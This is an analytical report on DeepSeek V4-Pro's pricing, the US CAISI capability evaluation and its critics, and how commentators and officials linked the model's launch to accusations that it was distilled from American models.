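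DeepSeek announced the August increase together with the official version of V4-Pro. The largest rise was 1,100%, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). It applied to the peak-hour price of cached input, which went from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan, while the price of new input tripled and that of output rose four and a half times. Peak hours total 35 a week, all during the working day in Beijing, so American customers mostly pay the lower rate.

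On September 11, DeepSeek cancelled its plan to send V4-Pro's traffic to the cheaper V4.1-Flash from September 14. It said it would keep selling V4-Pro at the same prices because users had asked for it (凤凰网's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026)). *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), from the model-hosting company Yotta Labs, still listed the August prices for V4-Pro on October 19.

### Rival prices at launch

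On launch day, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million tokens of new input and $30 per million tokens of output, and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25. DeepSeek said V4-Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4, which cost $2.50 and $15. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2 and $12. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations described V4 as at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. That is true of V4-Pro's output compared with GPT-5.4's, but V4-Pro's new input cost only 13% less than Gemini's.

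McGuire said V4-Pro was more expensive than two Chinese models that did about as well on most public tests, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1. But Gordon gives Kimi's output price as $4 per million tokens, compared with $3.48 for V4-Pro, so V4-Pro can be more expensive than Kimi only for work that involves much more reading than writing. The comparison was also out of date within days, and by May new input to V4-Pro cost less than half the $0.95 that Caixin (2026) gave for a competitor.

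### The same job at different prices

Suppose an AI agent repairs a program in ten steps. In total, it resends 800,000 cached tokens of code and earlier work, adds 50,000 new tokens of test results, and writes 10,000 tokens. The American model is GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.4. The amounts are in cents.

| | V4-Pro, April 24 | V4-Pro, May 1, list price | V4-Pro, May 1, with discount | GPT-5.4 mini, May 1 |
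|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 cached input tokens | 11.60 | 1.16 | 0.29 | 6.00 |
| 50,000 new input tokens | 8.70 | 8.70 | 2.18 | 3.75 |
| 10,000 output tokens | 3.48 | 3.48 | 0.87 | 4.50 |
| Total | 23.78 | 13.34 | 3.34 | 14.25 |

At its launch price, V4-Pro would have cost two thirds more than GPT-5.4 mini for the same job. A week later, it cost less than a quarter as much as GPT-5.4 mini, and most of the drop came from cached input. GPT-5.5 would have cost 55 cents for the new input and output, not counting cached input.

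The calculation assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. In practice, one may reason at greater length or take more steps, so the cost has to be measured on real tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this in an evaluation of V4-Pro published on May 1. It compared the models' average cost on tasks that both V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

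CAISI compared V4-Pro with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded those that did significantly worse than V4-Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. CAISI found the two models about equally capable overall. This method makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest model of a given quality. But it compares V4-Pro with its strongest American competitor on price, so the result doesn't contradict the much larger savings over GPT-5.5 that made headlines.

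CAISI also used DeepSeek's list prices, although the 75% discount was already in effect. The discount applied equally to all three rates, so it would have cut every V4-Pro bill to a quarter. At the prices customers paid, V4-Pro would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks, by 65% to 88%.

### Distillation and the cost of running a model

McGuire thinks that Chinese government subsidies and distillation probably both contribute to DeepSeek's low prices, and that distillation saves the company "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars" in research and development. But DeepSeek pays to develop V4 only once, while it pays for chips and electricity every time the model answers. Training V4 on Claude's answers doesn't change how much computation a model of its design needs per token. If the price did not cover that computation, DeepSeek would lose money on every request, however little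 it had spent on training.

The April discount is hard to explain by distillation for a similar reason. DeepSeek had finished training V4-Pro by April 24 and cut its price by three quarters within three days, so the training data was the same before and after the cut.

Distillation can lower running costs indirectly. Text from American models might have helped DeepSeek reach a given standard with fewer active parameters, though this is more plausible for V4-Flash than for V4-Pro. But a developer can get the same effect by distilling its own large models, and companies that have not been accused also offer low prices. Since September 22, OpenAI has sold GPT-6 Luna for $0.10 per million tokens of uncached input and $0.50 per million tokens of output, according to Yotta Labs. Both prices are lower than V4.1-Flash's at any hour, although V4.1-Flash is still cheaper for cached input.

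Other companies' prices for V4 give some idea of what it costs to run. DeepSeek gives the weights away, so a hosting company only has to cover the cost of running the model. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists one host's prices for V4-Flash as $0.09 and $0.18, about a third below DeepSeek's launch price, though the host offers only limited capacity for immediate answers at that rate. In October, Baidu charged $0.171 and $0.341 for the April version of V4-Pro, a tenth of DeepSeek's launch price and about two fifths of its price after the cut, according to MapleHill Labs' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

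Baidu may be selling below cost to attract customers, and Yotta Labs charges much more, $0.99 and $2.97. But if Baidu at least breaks even, V4-Pro's launch price was far above what the model now costs to run, and distillation is not needed to explain why the model is cheap.

### Other reasons for the low price

V4-Pro has just under four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, so it needs roughly four times as much computation per token on short texts. At launch, however, it cost more than twelve times as much. DeepSeek attributed the difference to "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to a Reuters report relayed by Digital Pakistan. After the discount, V4-Pro cost about three times as much as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek kept that ratio in August. Active parameters therefore explain the relative prices fairly well from late April onwards. The launch price looks like a way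 to limit demand for a model that DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve widely.

That doesn't explain why DeepSeek permanently cut the price so soon. It had predicted that V4-Pro would become cheaper once Huawei's new machines arrived in the second half of the year. Instead, the price fell before then and rose in August. DeepSeek did not say whether a better supply of Huawei chips had made the cut possible.

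The more efficient attention design probably matters most for cached input. A smaller cache lets DeepSeek store more customers' text at the same cost. On the list prices that CAISI used, V4-Pro's cached input cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.4 mini's, but its new input cost more than twice as much. Savings from distillation would give DeepSeek no particular reason to make cached input so much cheaper than the rest. The same pattern appeared in September, when V4.1-Flash's price for cached input fell by 60%, more than the other two rates, and DeepSeek linked the lower prices to the model's smaller cache.

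The evidence for subsidies is weaker. McGuire considers them likely because DeepSeek works closely with Huawei, but he gives no amount. Baidu's low price doesn't rule subsidies out, because cheap chips or electricity in China could help Baidu too.

DeepSeek could also have sold V4-Pro at a loss to win users. It made the discount permanent shortly before its first round of outside funding, which closed in June with about 10 billion yuan (roughly $1.5 billion) from Tencent, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. DeepSeek raised its prices two months later. In *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026), Caixin described the increase as a break from the long price war among Chinese AI developers.

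This sequence would make sense if DeepSeek sold cheaply while courting investors. It would make equal sense if the low prices attracted more traffic than DeepSeek's chips could handle, which would also explain why the company charges double during Chinese office hours. Baidu's price is some reason to doubt that DeepSeek was losing money at the reduced rates, but V4-Pro may have cost more to run in May than in October.

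### Whether prices have to recover development costs

Distillation could still affect prices by reducing the development costs a company has to recover. OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on research and training, and over time they need to earn that money back by charging more than their models cost to run. A company that avoided some of this spending by distilling their models could charge close to its running costs for years, while a competitor that did all its own research and training would eventually run out of money at the same price.

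This argument is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how much DeepSeek saved and how many tokens it sells. Suppose distillation saved it $300 million and it sold 100 trillion tokens over the model's life. Passing on the savings would lower the price by $3 per million tokens, which is nearly V4-Pro's launch price for output. If it sold ten times as many tokens, the reduction would be 30 cents per million.

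McGuire does not show how distillation could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek still had to pay for pre-training and for its own specialist teachers. Even the upper estimate for DeepSeek's alleged exchanges with Claude, 3.75 billion tokens, would cost less than $100,000 at Claude Opus 4.7's output price. Claude's text could have been worth far more to DeepSeek than it cost, since DeepSeek may have had no model that could write as well. But so little text is unlikely to have replaced hundreds of millions of dollars of research, so McGuire's estimate presumably assumes much more copying than Anthropic reported.

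Publishing the weights also limits how much of its development costs DeepSeek can recover through prices, because any hosting company can undercut it, as Baidu already does. DeepSeek therefore has to pay for much of its research with other money, whether or not it distilled American models. That money has come from High-Flyer and now from Tencent.

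## The US government's test of V4-Pro

CAISI's evaluation mainly tested what V4-Pro can do, and the price comparison was a small part of it. CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the best American ones, a longer lag than DeepSeek had reported. V4-Pro did well on familiar public tests and much worse on two whose questions are not public. Kratsios had similarly said the week before that distilled models seem to match American ones "on select benchmarks".

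### DeepSeek's own scores

In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company writes that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". These are some of the scores it published, in per cent, with the models at high reasoning settings:

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
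| SimpleQA-Verified (factual knowledge) | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 93.5 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (work on a command line) | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| HMMT, February 2026 (contest mathematics) | 95.2 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 94.7 |
| Apex (very hard contest mathematics) | 38.3 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 |

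V4-Pro is close to the American models on most of these tests, but its mathematics results are uneven, even in DeepSeek's own figures. GPT-5.4 leads by less than three points on the easier contest and by almost 16 on the harder one.

DeepSeek made more modest claims about agent work. On a private test built from 30 tasks its engineers had faced, V4-Pro passed 67%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. Just over half said yes and another 39% leaned toward yes, though they were judging their employer's product.

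### How CAISI tested the model

CAISI ran V4-Pro on rented Nvidia chips in April, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It used nine benchmarks in five domains and gave each domain equal weight.

Two of the nine tests were held out, meaning their questions are not public. Published questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case the model can score well by remembering the answers. One held-out test was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Only a few outside parties may have seen that part. The other was PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself. In PortBench, the model must rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language.

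| Domain | Benchmark | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 79% | 63% | – |
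| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| Overall score | | 800 | 1260 | 999 | 749 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking exercises from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. CAISI ran V4-Pro on only some of them and estimated its result for the whole set.

### What a gap of 460 points means

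The overall scores come from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The version CAISI used gives every model one number for ability, θ, and every task one number for difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)).

The method finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Because it estimates the difficulty of each task, it can compare models that did not all take the same tests. CAISI used results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

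The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), equal exp(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio is the same for every task. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead multiplies the odds by three. GPT-5.5 leads V4-Pro by 1260 − 800 = 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds of solving a given task are about 3^2.3 ≈ 12 times V4-Pro's. With CAISI's margin of error of 28 points for each model, the range is roughly 10 to 16 times.

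In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the scale slightly differently, with 400 points corresponding to a factor of ten. If CAISI used the same scale in May but rounded, the factor is 14.

Twelve times the odds is not twelve times the success rate:

| V4-Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
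| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

On a benchmark split evenly between tasks like those in the first row and tasks like those in the last, V4-Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%. Their actual scores on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 were close to these. On a test of easy tasks, the same difference in ability would produce almost no difference in scores, so V4-Pro's results in mathematics are strong partly because every leading model now scores near the maximum on those tests.

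A ceiling cannot explain all the results. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, by one to five points, and lost to it by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's formula assumes that ability is a single quantity, in which case the same model should score higher on every test, apart from chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that a model with an ordinary total can still have a surprising pattern of passes and failures, as V4-Pro does with its total of 800.

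### From points to months

CAISI fitted one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones, then estimated how many months earlier the American models had reached the same level. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months before.

The lag and the 460-point gap measure different things. GPT-5.5 came out hours before V4 and scored 261 points higher than Opus 4.6. If OpenAI had held it back for a month, V4-Pro would have been 199 points behind the best model in CAISI's table, or about a factor of three in odds, but it would still have matched a model from the previous August.

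CAISI contrasts its estimate of an eight-month lag with the lag of about two months that it infers from DeepSeek's benchmark tables. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, so the two sides disagree by less than CAISI's comparison suggests. DeepSeek's estimate also covers only reasoning, while three of CAISI's five domains (cyber, software engineering and abstract reasoning) involve long practical work or unfamiliar puzzles.

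Other estimates fall on both sides of eight months. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that the best models' scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, seven months is a gap of only about eight points. The 90% confidence interval for the score of a single model, OpenAI's o3, is more than three points wide, or nearly three months of progress, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

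### Objections to the evaluation

The most detailed criticism came from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They attributed the large gap in points to three benchmarks: the hacking test, for which CAISI had extrapolated V4's result; PortBench, which is private; and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI had scored differently from the public leaderboard.

Three tests make up half of the total weight in CAISI's evaluation. The hacking test is the only one in the cyber domain, ARC-AGI-2 is the only one in abstract reasoning, and PortBench is half of software engineering. On the other six tests, V4-Pro is roughly level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek had reported. The accuracy of the eight-month figure depends heavily on whether the first three tests deserve so much weight.

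CAISI had anticipated some of these objections. It says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It discloses its different scoring of ARC-AGI-2, which it applied to every model. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation.

CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked them after seeing how V4 did on them. It could still have picked kinds of test on which Chinese models were already known to be weak, and its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 used neither PortBench nor ARC-AGI-2. But there was a good reason to add harder tests, since four models that differ greatly on PortBench all score at least 90% in mathematics.

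Outsiders also can't check PortBench. CAISI has promised a detailed description, but publishing the tasks would defeat the test's purpose by letting developers train on them. PortBench awards partial marks, while the formula above accepts only success or failure, and CAISI does not say how it converted the marks.

Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI and Epoch AI run agents. Both organizations give every model a simple set of tools, and CAISI sets a fixed token budget, although developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding software. Brand and Lambert mention that Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, had recently switched programming languages in a million-line change, a job that simple tests would suggest is beyond current AI.

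A poor setup distorts the comparison only if it lowers V4-Pro's scores more than the other models', and there is slight evidence that it did. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4-Pro scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's own setup and 74% in CAISI's, a drop of almost seven points. Opus 4.6's score was only about two points lower in CAISI's table than in DeepSeek's. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens, which is more generous than CAISI's budget.

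The two critics do not agree about the true gap. Brand believes that open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the US government, which had accused Chinese laboratories of distillation a week earlier and would welcome a widening American lead. But CAISI also published findings that favour DeepSeek, including that V4-Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and usually cheaper than its American counterpart. The Decoder's better argument is that CAISI's chart shows the gap growing, while the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. Lambert distrusts that index too. 4o4-ai's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* summarises his view that developers adjust their training to raise such scores, which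 makes rankings a less reliable guide to how useful the models are in practice.

### Other tests of V4

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, gives some independent support to both DeepSeek and CAISI, though it covers only hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5 on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the strongest models at hacking even when it was new.

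The British testers ran only a few simulated attacks, so they treat those results as weaker evidence. They also think their setup slightly underestimates open models. Still, like CAISI, they found that V4-Pro is closer to the frontier on short, self-contained problems than on long ones.

The two institutes disagree on the trend. UK AISI found that open models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But it warned that this did not show whether open models would match the recent jumps by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI's comparison includes GPT-5.5, which may explain part of the difference.

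V4-Pro improved after the preview. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, gave the August version 59.7 on its test of professional work, up 10.6 points from April. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 66.8. In October, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put V4.1-Flash at 81.1 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, against 83.4 for the leading Anthropic model. As of late 2026, V4-Pro is still a strong open-weight model, but it clearly trails the best American systems, and it trails its own smaller successor on most of the tests that DeepSeek cites.

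### What uneven scores say about distillation

CAISI does not mention distillation in its evaluation. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a finding about Chinese models in general in a joint report published in November, which says that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

Distillation could produce scores like V4-Pro's, because a student model improves most in the subjects its teacher's answers cover. A collection of answers on mathematics, science and everyday programming may contain few examples of rewriting a whole program or solving an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

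The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes a more specific version of this argument about a Moonshot model. Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 76% for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of that kind, so Claude's answers would contain little material on the subject, and a model trained on them would be weak at it.

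This explanation fits V4-Pro less well. It could account for the low score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, but V4-Pro lagged just as much on translating programs and solving abstract puzzles, and there is no reason for an American model's filters to block those requests.

Several other explanations fit the same scores. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and developers tend to choose flattering ones. When it released V4.1-Flash, its figures showed the model ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while early outside tests suggested good value for money more than a clear lead, as Franzen (2026) reported in *VentureBeat*. Selective reporting can explain why V4 looked better in DeepSeek's report than in CAISI's, but not why its scores were uneven within CAISI's own table.

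Contamination can explain some of that. If V4's training text included published questions or close copies, its scores would be too high on public tests but not on held-out ones. But V4-Pro also did badly on the hacking exercises, which come from a public platform.

Narrow training fits the test results best. The reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for its mathematics and coding specialists makes a model strong at short problems with a definite solution, whether or not it was also trained on Claude's answers. The August version's improvement on professional tasks also suggests that some of the preview's weaknesses came from unfinished post-training, although DeepSeek could have used the outputs of American models in the later training too.

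GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's small model, has nearly the same profile as V4-Pro, with 41% on PortBench, 32% on the hacking test and at least 90% on all three mathematics tests. Nobody accuses OpenAI of copying a competitor to make it. It may well be distilled from a larger OpenAI model, since laboratories often make small models that way, and DeepSeek says it distilled V4-Pro from its own specialist models. So even if uneven scores reliably indicated distillation, they would not show whose model had been used.

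Individual answers would be more informative than totals. If V4-Pro repeatedly made the same unusual mistakes as one American model, and other models of similar ability did not, the pattern would be hard to explain by narrow training. CAISI published only percentages, so outsiders cannot make that comparison from its results.

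## How commentators tied the launch to the accusations

By the time CAISI published its scores on May 1, journalists and think tanks had been linking V4 to the American accusations for a week. They often ran together five claims:

1. DeepSeek queried American models in breach of the providers' terms.
2. DeepSeek trained V4 on the answers.
3. The answers account for much of V4's ability.
4. The answers account for V4's low price.
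5. The White House and DeepSeek timed the memo and the launch to each other.

The claims that DeepSeek collected answers from Claude, trained V4 on them, and gained much from doing so each need their own evidence. DeepSeek could have used the answers only in experiments it later abandoned, or trained V4 on them and gained very little. The dates of the two announcements don't show how DeepSeek trained V4 in the months before.

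### What was public in April

The claim about queries had by far the best support. In February, OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused DeepSeek by name, based on activity on their own services, although neither published its logs. OpenAI told Congress of evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026), which leaves open how far the attempts succeeded.

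Nobody had published direct evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on such answers. The closest thing was Bloomberg's February story about OpenAI's letter, reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Distilled US Models To Gain an Edge*. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had warned that DeepSeek was extracting results from American models to train "the next generation" of R1, presumably V4. But this was Bloomberg's summary of the letter, and it describes what DeepSeek wanted the answers for, which may differ from what went into the finished model. FDD made a similar connection the next day, noting that the alleged copying had continued while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model. The anonymous official who told Reuters about the Blackwell chips that month also thought the coming model had probably relied on distillation.

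All of these statements came about two months before outsiders could examine V4. DeepSeek's technical report then left the question open, because the company did not disclose who or what had written its fine-tuning data. The KAIST researchers who found that V4-Pro writes like GPT did not publish until October.

There was even less evidence about whether distillation contributed to V4's ability. In February, before V4's release, Anthropic had claimed that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it offered no measurement of the effect.

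Kratsios had written that distillation lets foreign actors release products "at a fraction of the cost", but he gave no example and did not specify whether he meant the cost of developing a model or the price customers pay. American officials had also explained DeepSeek's low costs in other ways. In January 2025, according to Asia Times, Howard Lutnick, soon to be Commerce Secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had built its models "dirt cheap" with Nvidia chips bought through third countries and data from Meta's open platform. From April 24, anyone could also read how V4's attention design reduces the cost of running the model.

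DeepSeek seems to have planned a late-April launch well before Kratsios's memo came out. The Information (2026) reported on April 3 that V4 was likely to appear within weeks. On April 10, CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) relayed a Chinese news report that Liang Wenfeng had told his staff to expect the launch late that month. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet* (2026) appeared three days before the memo. The memo could therefore have influenced the day or hour of the launch, but hardly more than that.

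Washington was acting on its own schedule. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* dates the introduction of the House's model-theft bill to April 15. The House Select Committee on China held a hearing on Chinese theft of AI technology the next day. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the memo as the first major American response to months of complaints from the companies.

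The Next Web proposed another explanation, that DeepSeek deliberately launched V4 about a year after R1. But R1 came out in January 2025, fifteen months before V4, so the dates don't fit an anniversary well.

### How the news agencies worded the connection

The three big news agencies, Reuters, AP and AFP, each put the launch and the accusation in the same story and left readers to work out the connection. None of them reported that DeepSeek had built V4 from American models' outputs.

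Baptista and Wang wrote for Reuters that the launch came "one day after the White House accused China" of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property. They added that DeepSeek had been "at the centre of that controversy", citing Washington's accusation that it had obtained banned Nvidia chips and Anthropic and OpenAI's accusations of distillation. Both statements are accurate, but "that controversy" covered a memo about distillation that named no company, a separate charge about hardware, and complaints from two private companies. A hurried reader would conclude that the White House had accused DeepSeek the day before the launch.

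Chan and O'Brien (2026), reporting for AP in *China's DeepSeek rolls out a long-anticipated update of its AI model*, were more careful. They attributed each accusation to whoever had made it and kept Kratsios's phrase about entities "principally based in China". But they summarised the companies' complaint as DeepSeek "unfairly building its technology off their own", which suggests that DeepSeek relied on the companies' technology more heavily than the companies had shown.

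AFP's report, as published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, linked the launch to the accusations with the word "Meanwhile". *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (Muller, 2026), which combined Reuters and AFP material for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, first reported that the United States and American competitors had accused DeepSeek of "improper and illegal conduct". Its next paragraph covered Thursday's allegation against "Chinese entities", so the memo reads like an example of the accusations against DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) opened instead with V4's coding scores and its challenge to American rivals.

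Other outlets were less cautious. Asia Times covered the memo and V4's "teacher" models in the same article and said DeepSeek had been "explicit about its methods", but did not say that DeepSeek had trained those teachers itself. Most readers would assume the teachers were American, since the article was about the unauthorised extraction of American technology. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* had more reason to mention theft accusations in its headline, because it was referring to the State Department's cable, which did name DeepSeek.

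AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (2026) opens by describing V4's launch as "triggering immediate backlash from Washington". The memo is dated the day before, as the newsletter correctly notes further down, so only the cable could have been a reaction to the launch.

### What American officials said about V4

No American official appears to have publicly tied V4 itself to distillation in the week of the launch. Kratsios named no companies or models, and the parts of the State Department's cable that Reuters published do not mention V4. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the memo in *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026), but he issued that statement before V4 was released, and it was about China's conduct in general.

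Moolenaar had gone further on April 16, telling his committee that Chinese laboratories lack the chips to develop models on their own and "prefer to simply steal them", and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all "verified that this is happening". Those three companies were the ones making the complaint, so their verification was not independent. On April 29, he and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House homeland security committee, opened an investigation into the risks of Chinese AI models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as examples of the models' developers, and mentions growing concern about unauthorised distillation by companies based in China.

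The administration has been more specific about other models. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that David Sacks publicly linked DeepSeek's technology to OpenAI's within nine days of R1's release. In July 2026, the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Officials' silence about V4 in April is weak evidence either way, since they may have had no comparable information or may have kept quiet because Trump was due in Beijing three weeks later.

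### Three responses from the Council on Foreign Relations

In the days after the launch, the Council on Foreign Relations published responses from three of its fellows. The introduction calls Kratsios's accusation "a broadside widely seen as directed at DeepSeek" without naming anyone who saw it that way. The Reuters, AP and Asia Times stories don't quote anyone saying the accusation was directed at DeepSeek either. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, came fairly close to saying so when it said the memo came just over a year after DeepSeek released a chatbot that many experts had attributed to distillation.

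Connecting the launch to the accusations was natural, since DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese AI company and the State Department named it a day later. However, Anthropic had detected far more traffic from Moonshot and MiniMax than from DeepSeek.

Jessica Brandt drew the strongest conclusion about V4. She noted that DeepSeek had released the model a day after the White House accused Chinese actors of extracting capabilities from American systems, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had recently made the same accusation. "In other words," she said, V4's capabilities reflect "at least in part" access to illicitly obtained American intellectual property.

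Brandt argues from what Chinese companies did on American platforms to a conclusion about what went into V4. To get there, she has to assume that DeepSeek trained V4 on answers it had obtained illicitly and that the training improved the model, but she states neither assumption. She also assumes that the answers are American property, which is legally doubtful.

The assumption about training is reasonable. A company that disguises its accounts presumably means to use what it collects, and DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a new model during the period OpenAI complained about. Because Brandt wrote "at least in part", she would be right even if V4 would have been almost as good without any text from American models. If she meant a large benefit, she needed evidence that nobody had published.

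Brandt also recommended imposing financial sanctions on the companies involved and adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. Neither measure depends on her conclusion about V4, because the government has a reason to act if it can show that a company used fraudulent accounts to extract answers, whether or not those answers improved any model.

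An article in Just Security made a similar argument about earlier models. It said it was "now clear" that China's apparent efficiency gains after R1 "did not rest on engineering alone", and cited the companies' disclosures of February 2026. Those disclosures describe attempts to extract answers, but they don't show how much the answers reduced the cost of building a model.

Michael Horowitz incorrectly wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of creating over 24,000 fake accounts and holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Only Anthropic gave those totals, which cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. It attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, so Horowitz's figure for exchanges was about a hundred times too high.

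The mistake exaggerates how much Claude could have contributed to V4, but Horowitz's main argument is about adoption and doesn't depend on how DeepSeek trained the model. He thinks a cheap, open model that is good enough can spread Chinese influence, especially in poorer countries, even if American models remain better.

**Chris McGuire** was the one who tied distillation to V4's price. He also wrote that the White House had accused Chinese firms "including DeepSeek", which matches the State Department's cable but not Kratsios's memo. He gave DeepSeek more credit than many of its critics did, calling V4's attention design a real engineering achievement and a sign that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace with American ones in algorithmic efficiency. He did not try to separate the design's effect on the low price from the effects of distillation and subsidies.

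### Researchers who doubt that distillation explains much

Nathan Lambert predicted in February that DeepSeek's use of Claude would hardly affect V4. One of his reasons, explained in Interconnects, was that the best models now need a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes up most of the computation, he wrote, and a developer cannot replace them with another model's text. He added that copying answers is harder than it sounds, because training on a particular teacher model sometimes makes the student worse for no obvious reason.

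Lambert acknowledged that a laboratory with no good way to train a skill can improve enormously by distilling data from the model that is best at it. He also described distillation as a way for companies that are short of chips to get more computing power, because the American provider's machines generate the examples. That gives DeepSeek a stronger motive than most to query American models, even if the benefit turns out to be modest.

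*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a June essay written at the American AI company Zyphra, likewise describes distilled text as mostly "cold-start data" that prepares a model for reinforcement learning, the stage that produces the large improvements.

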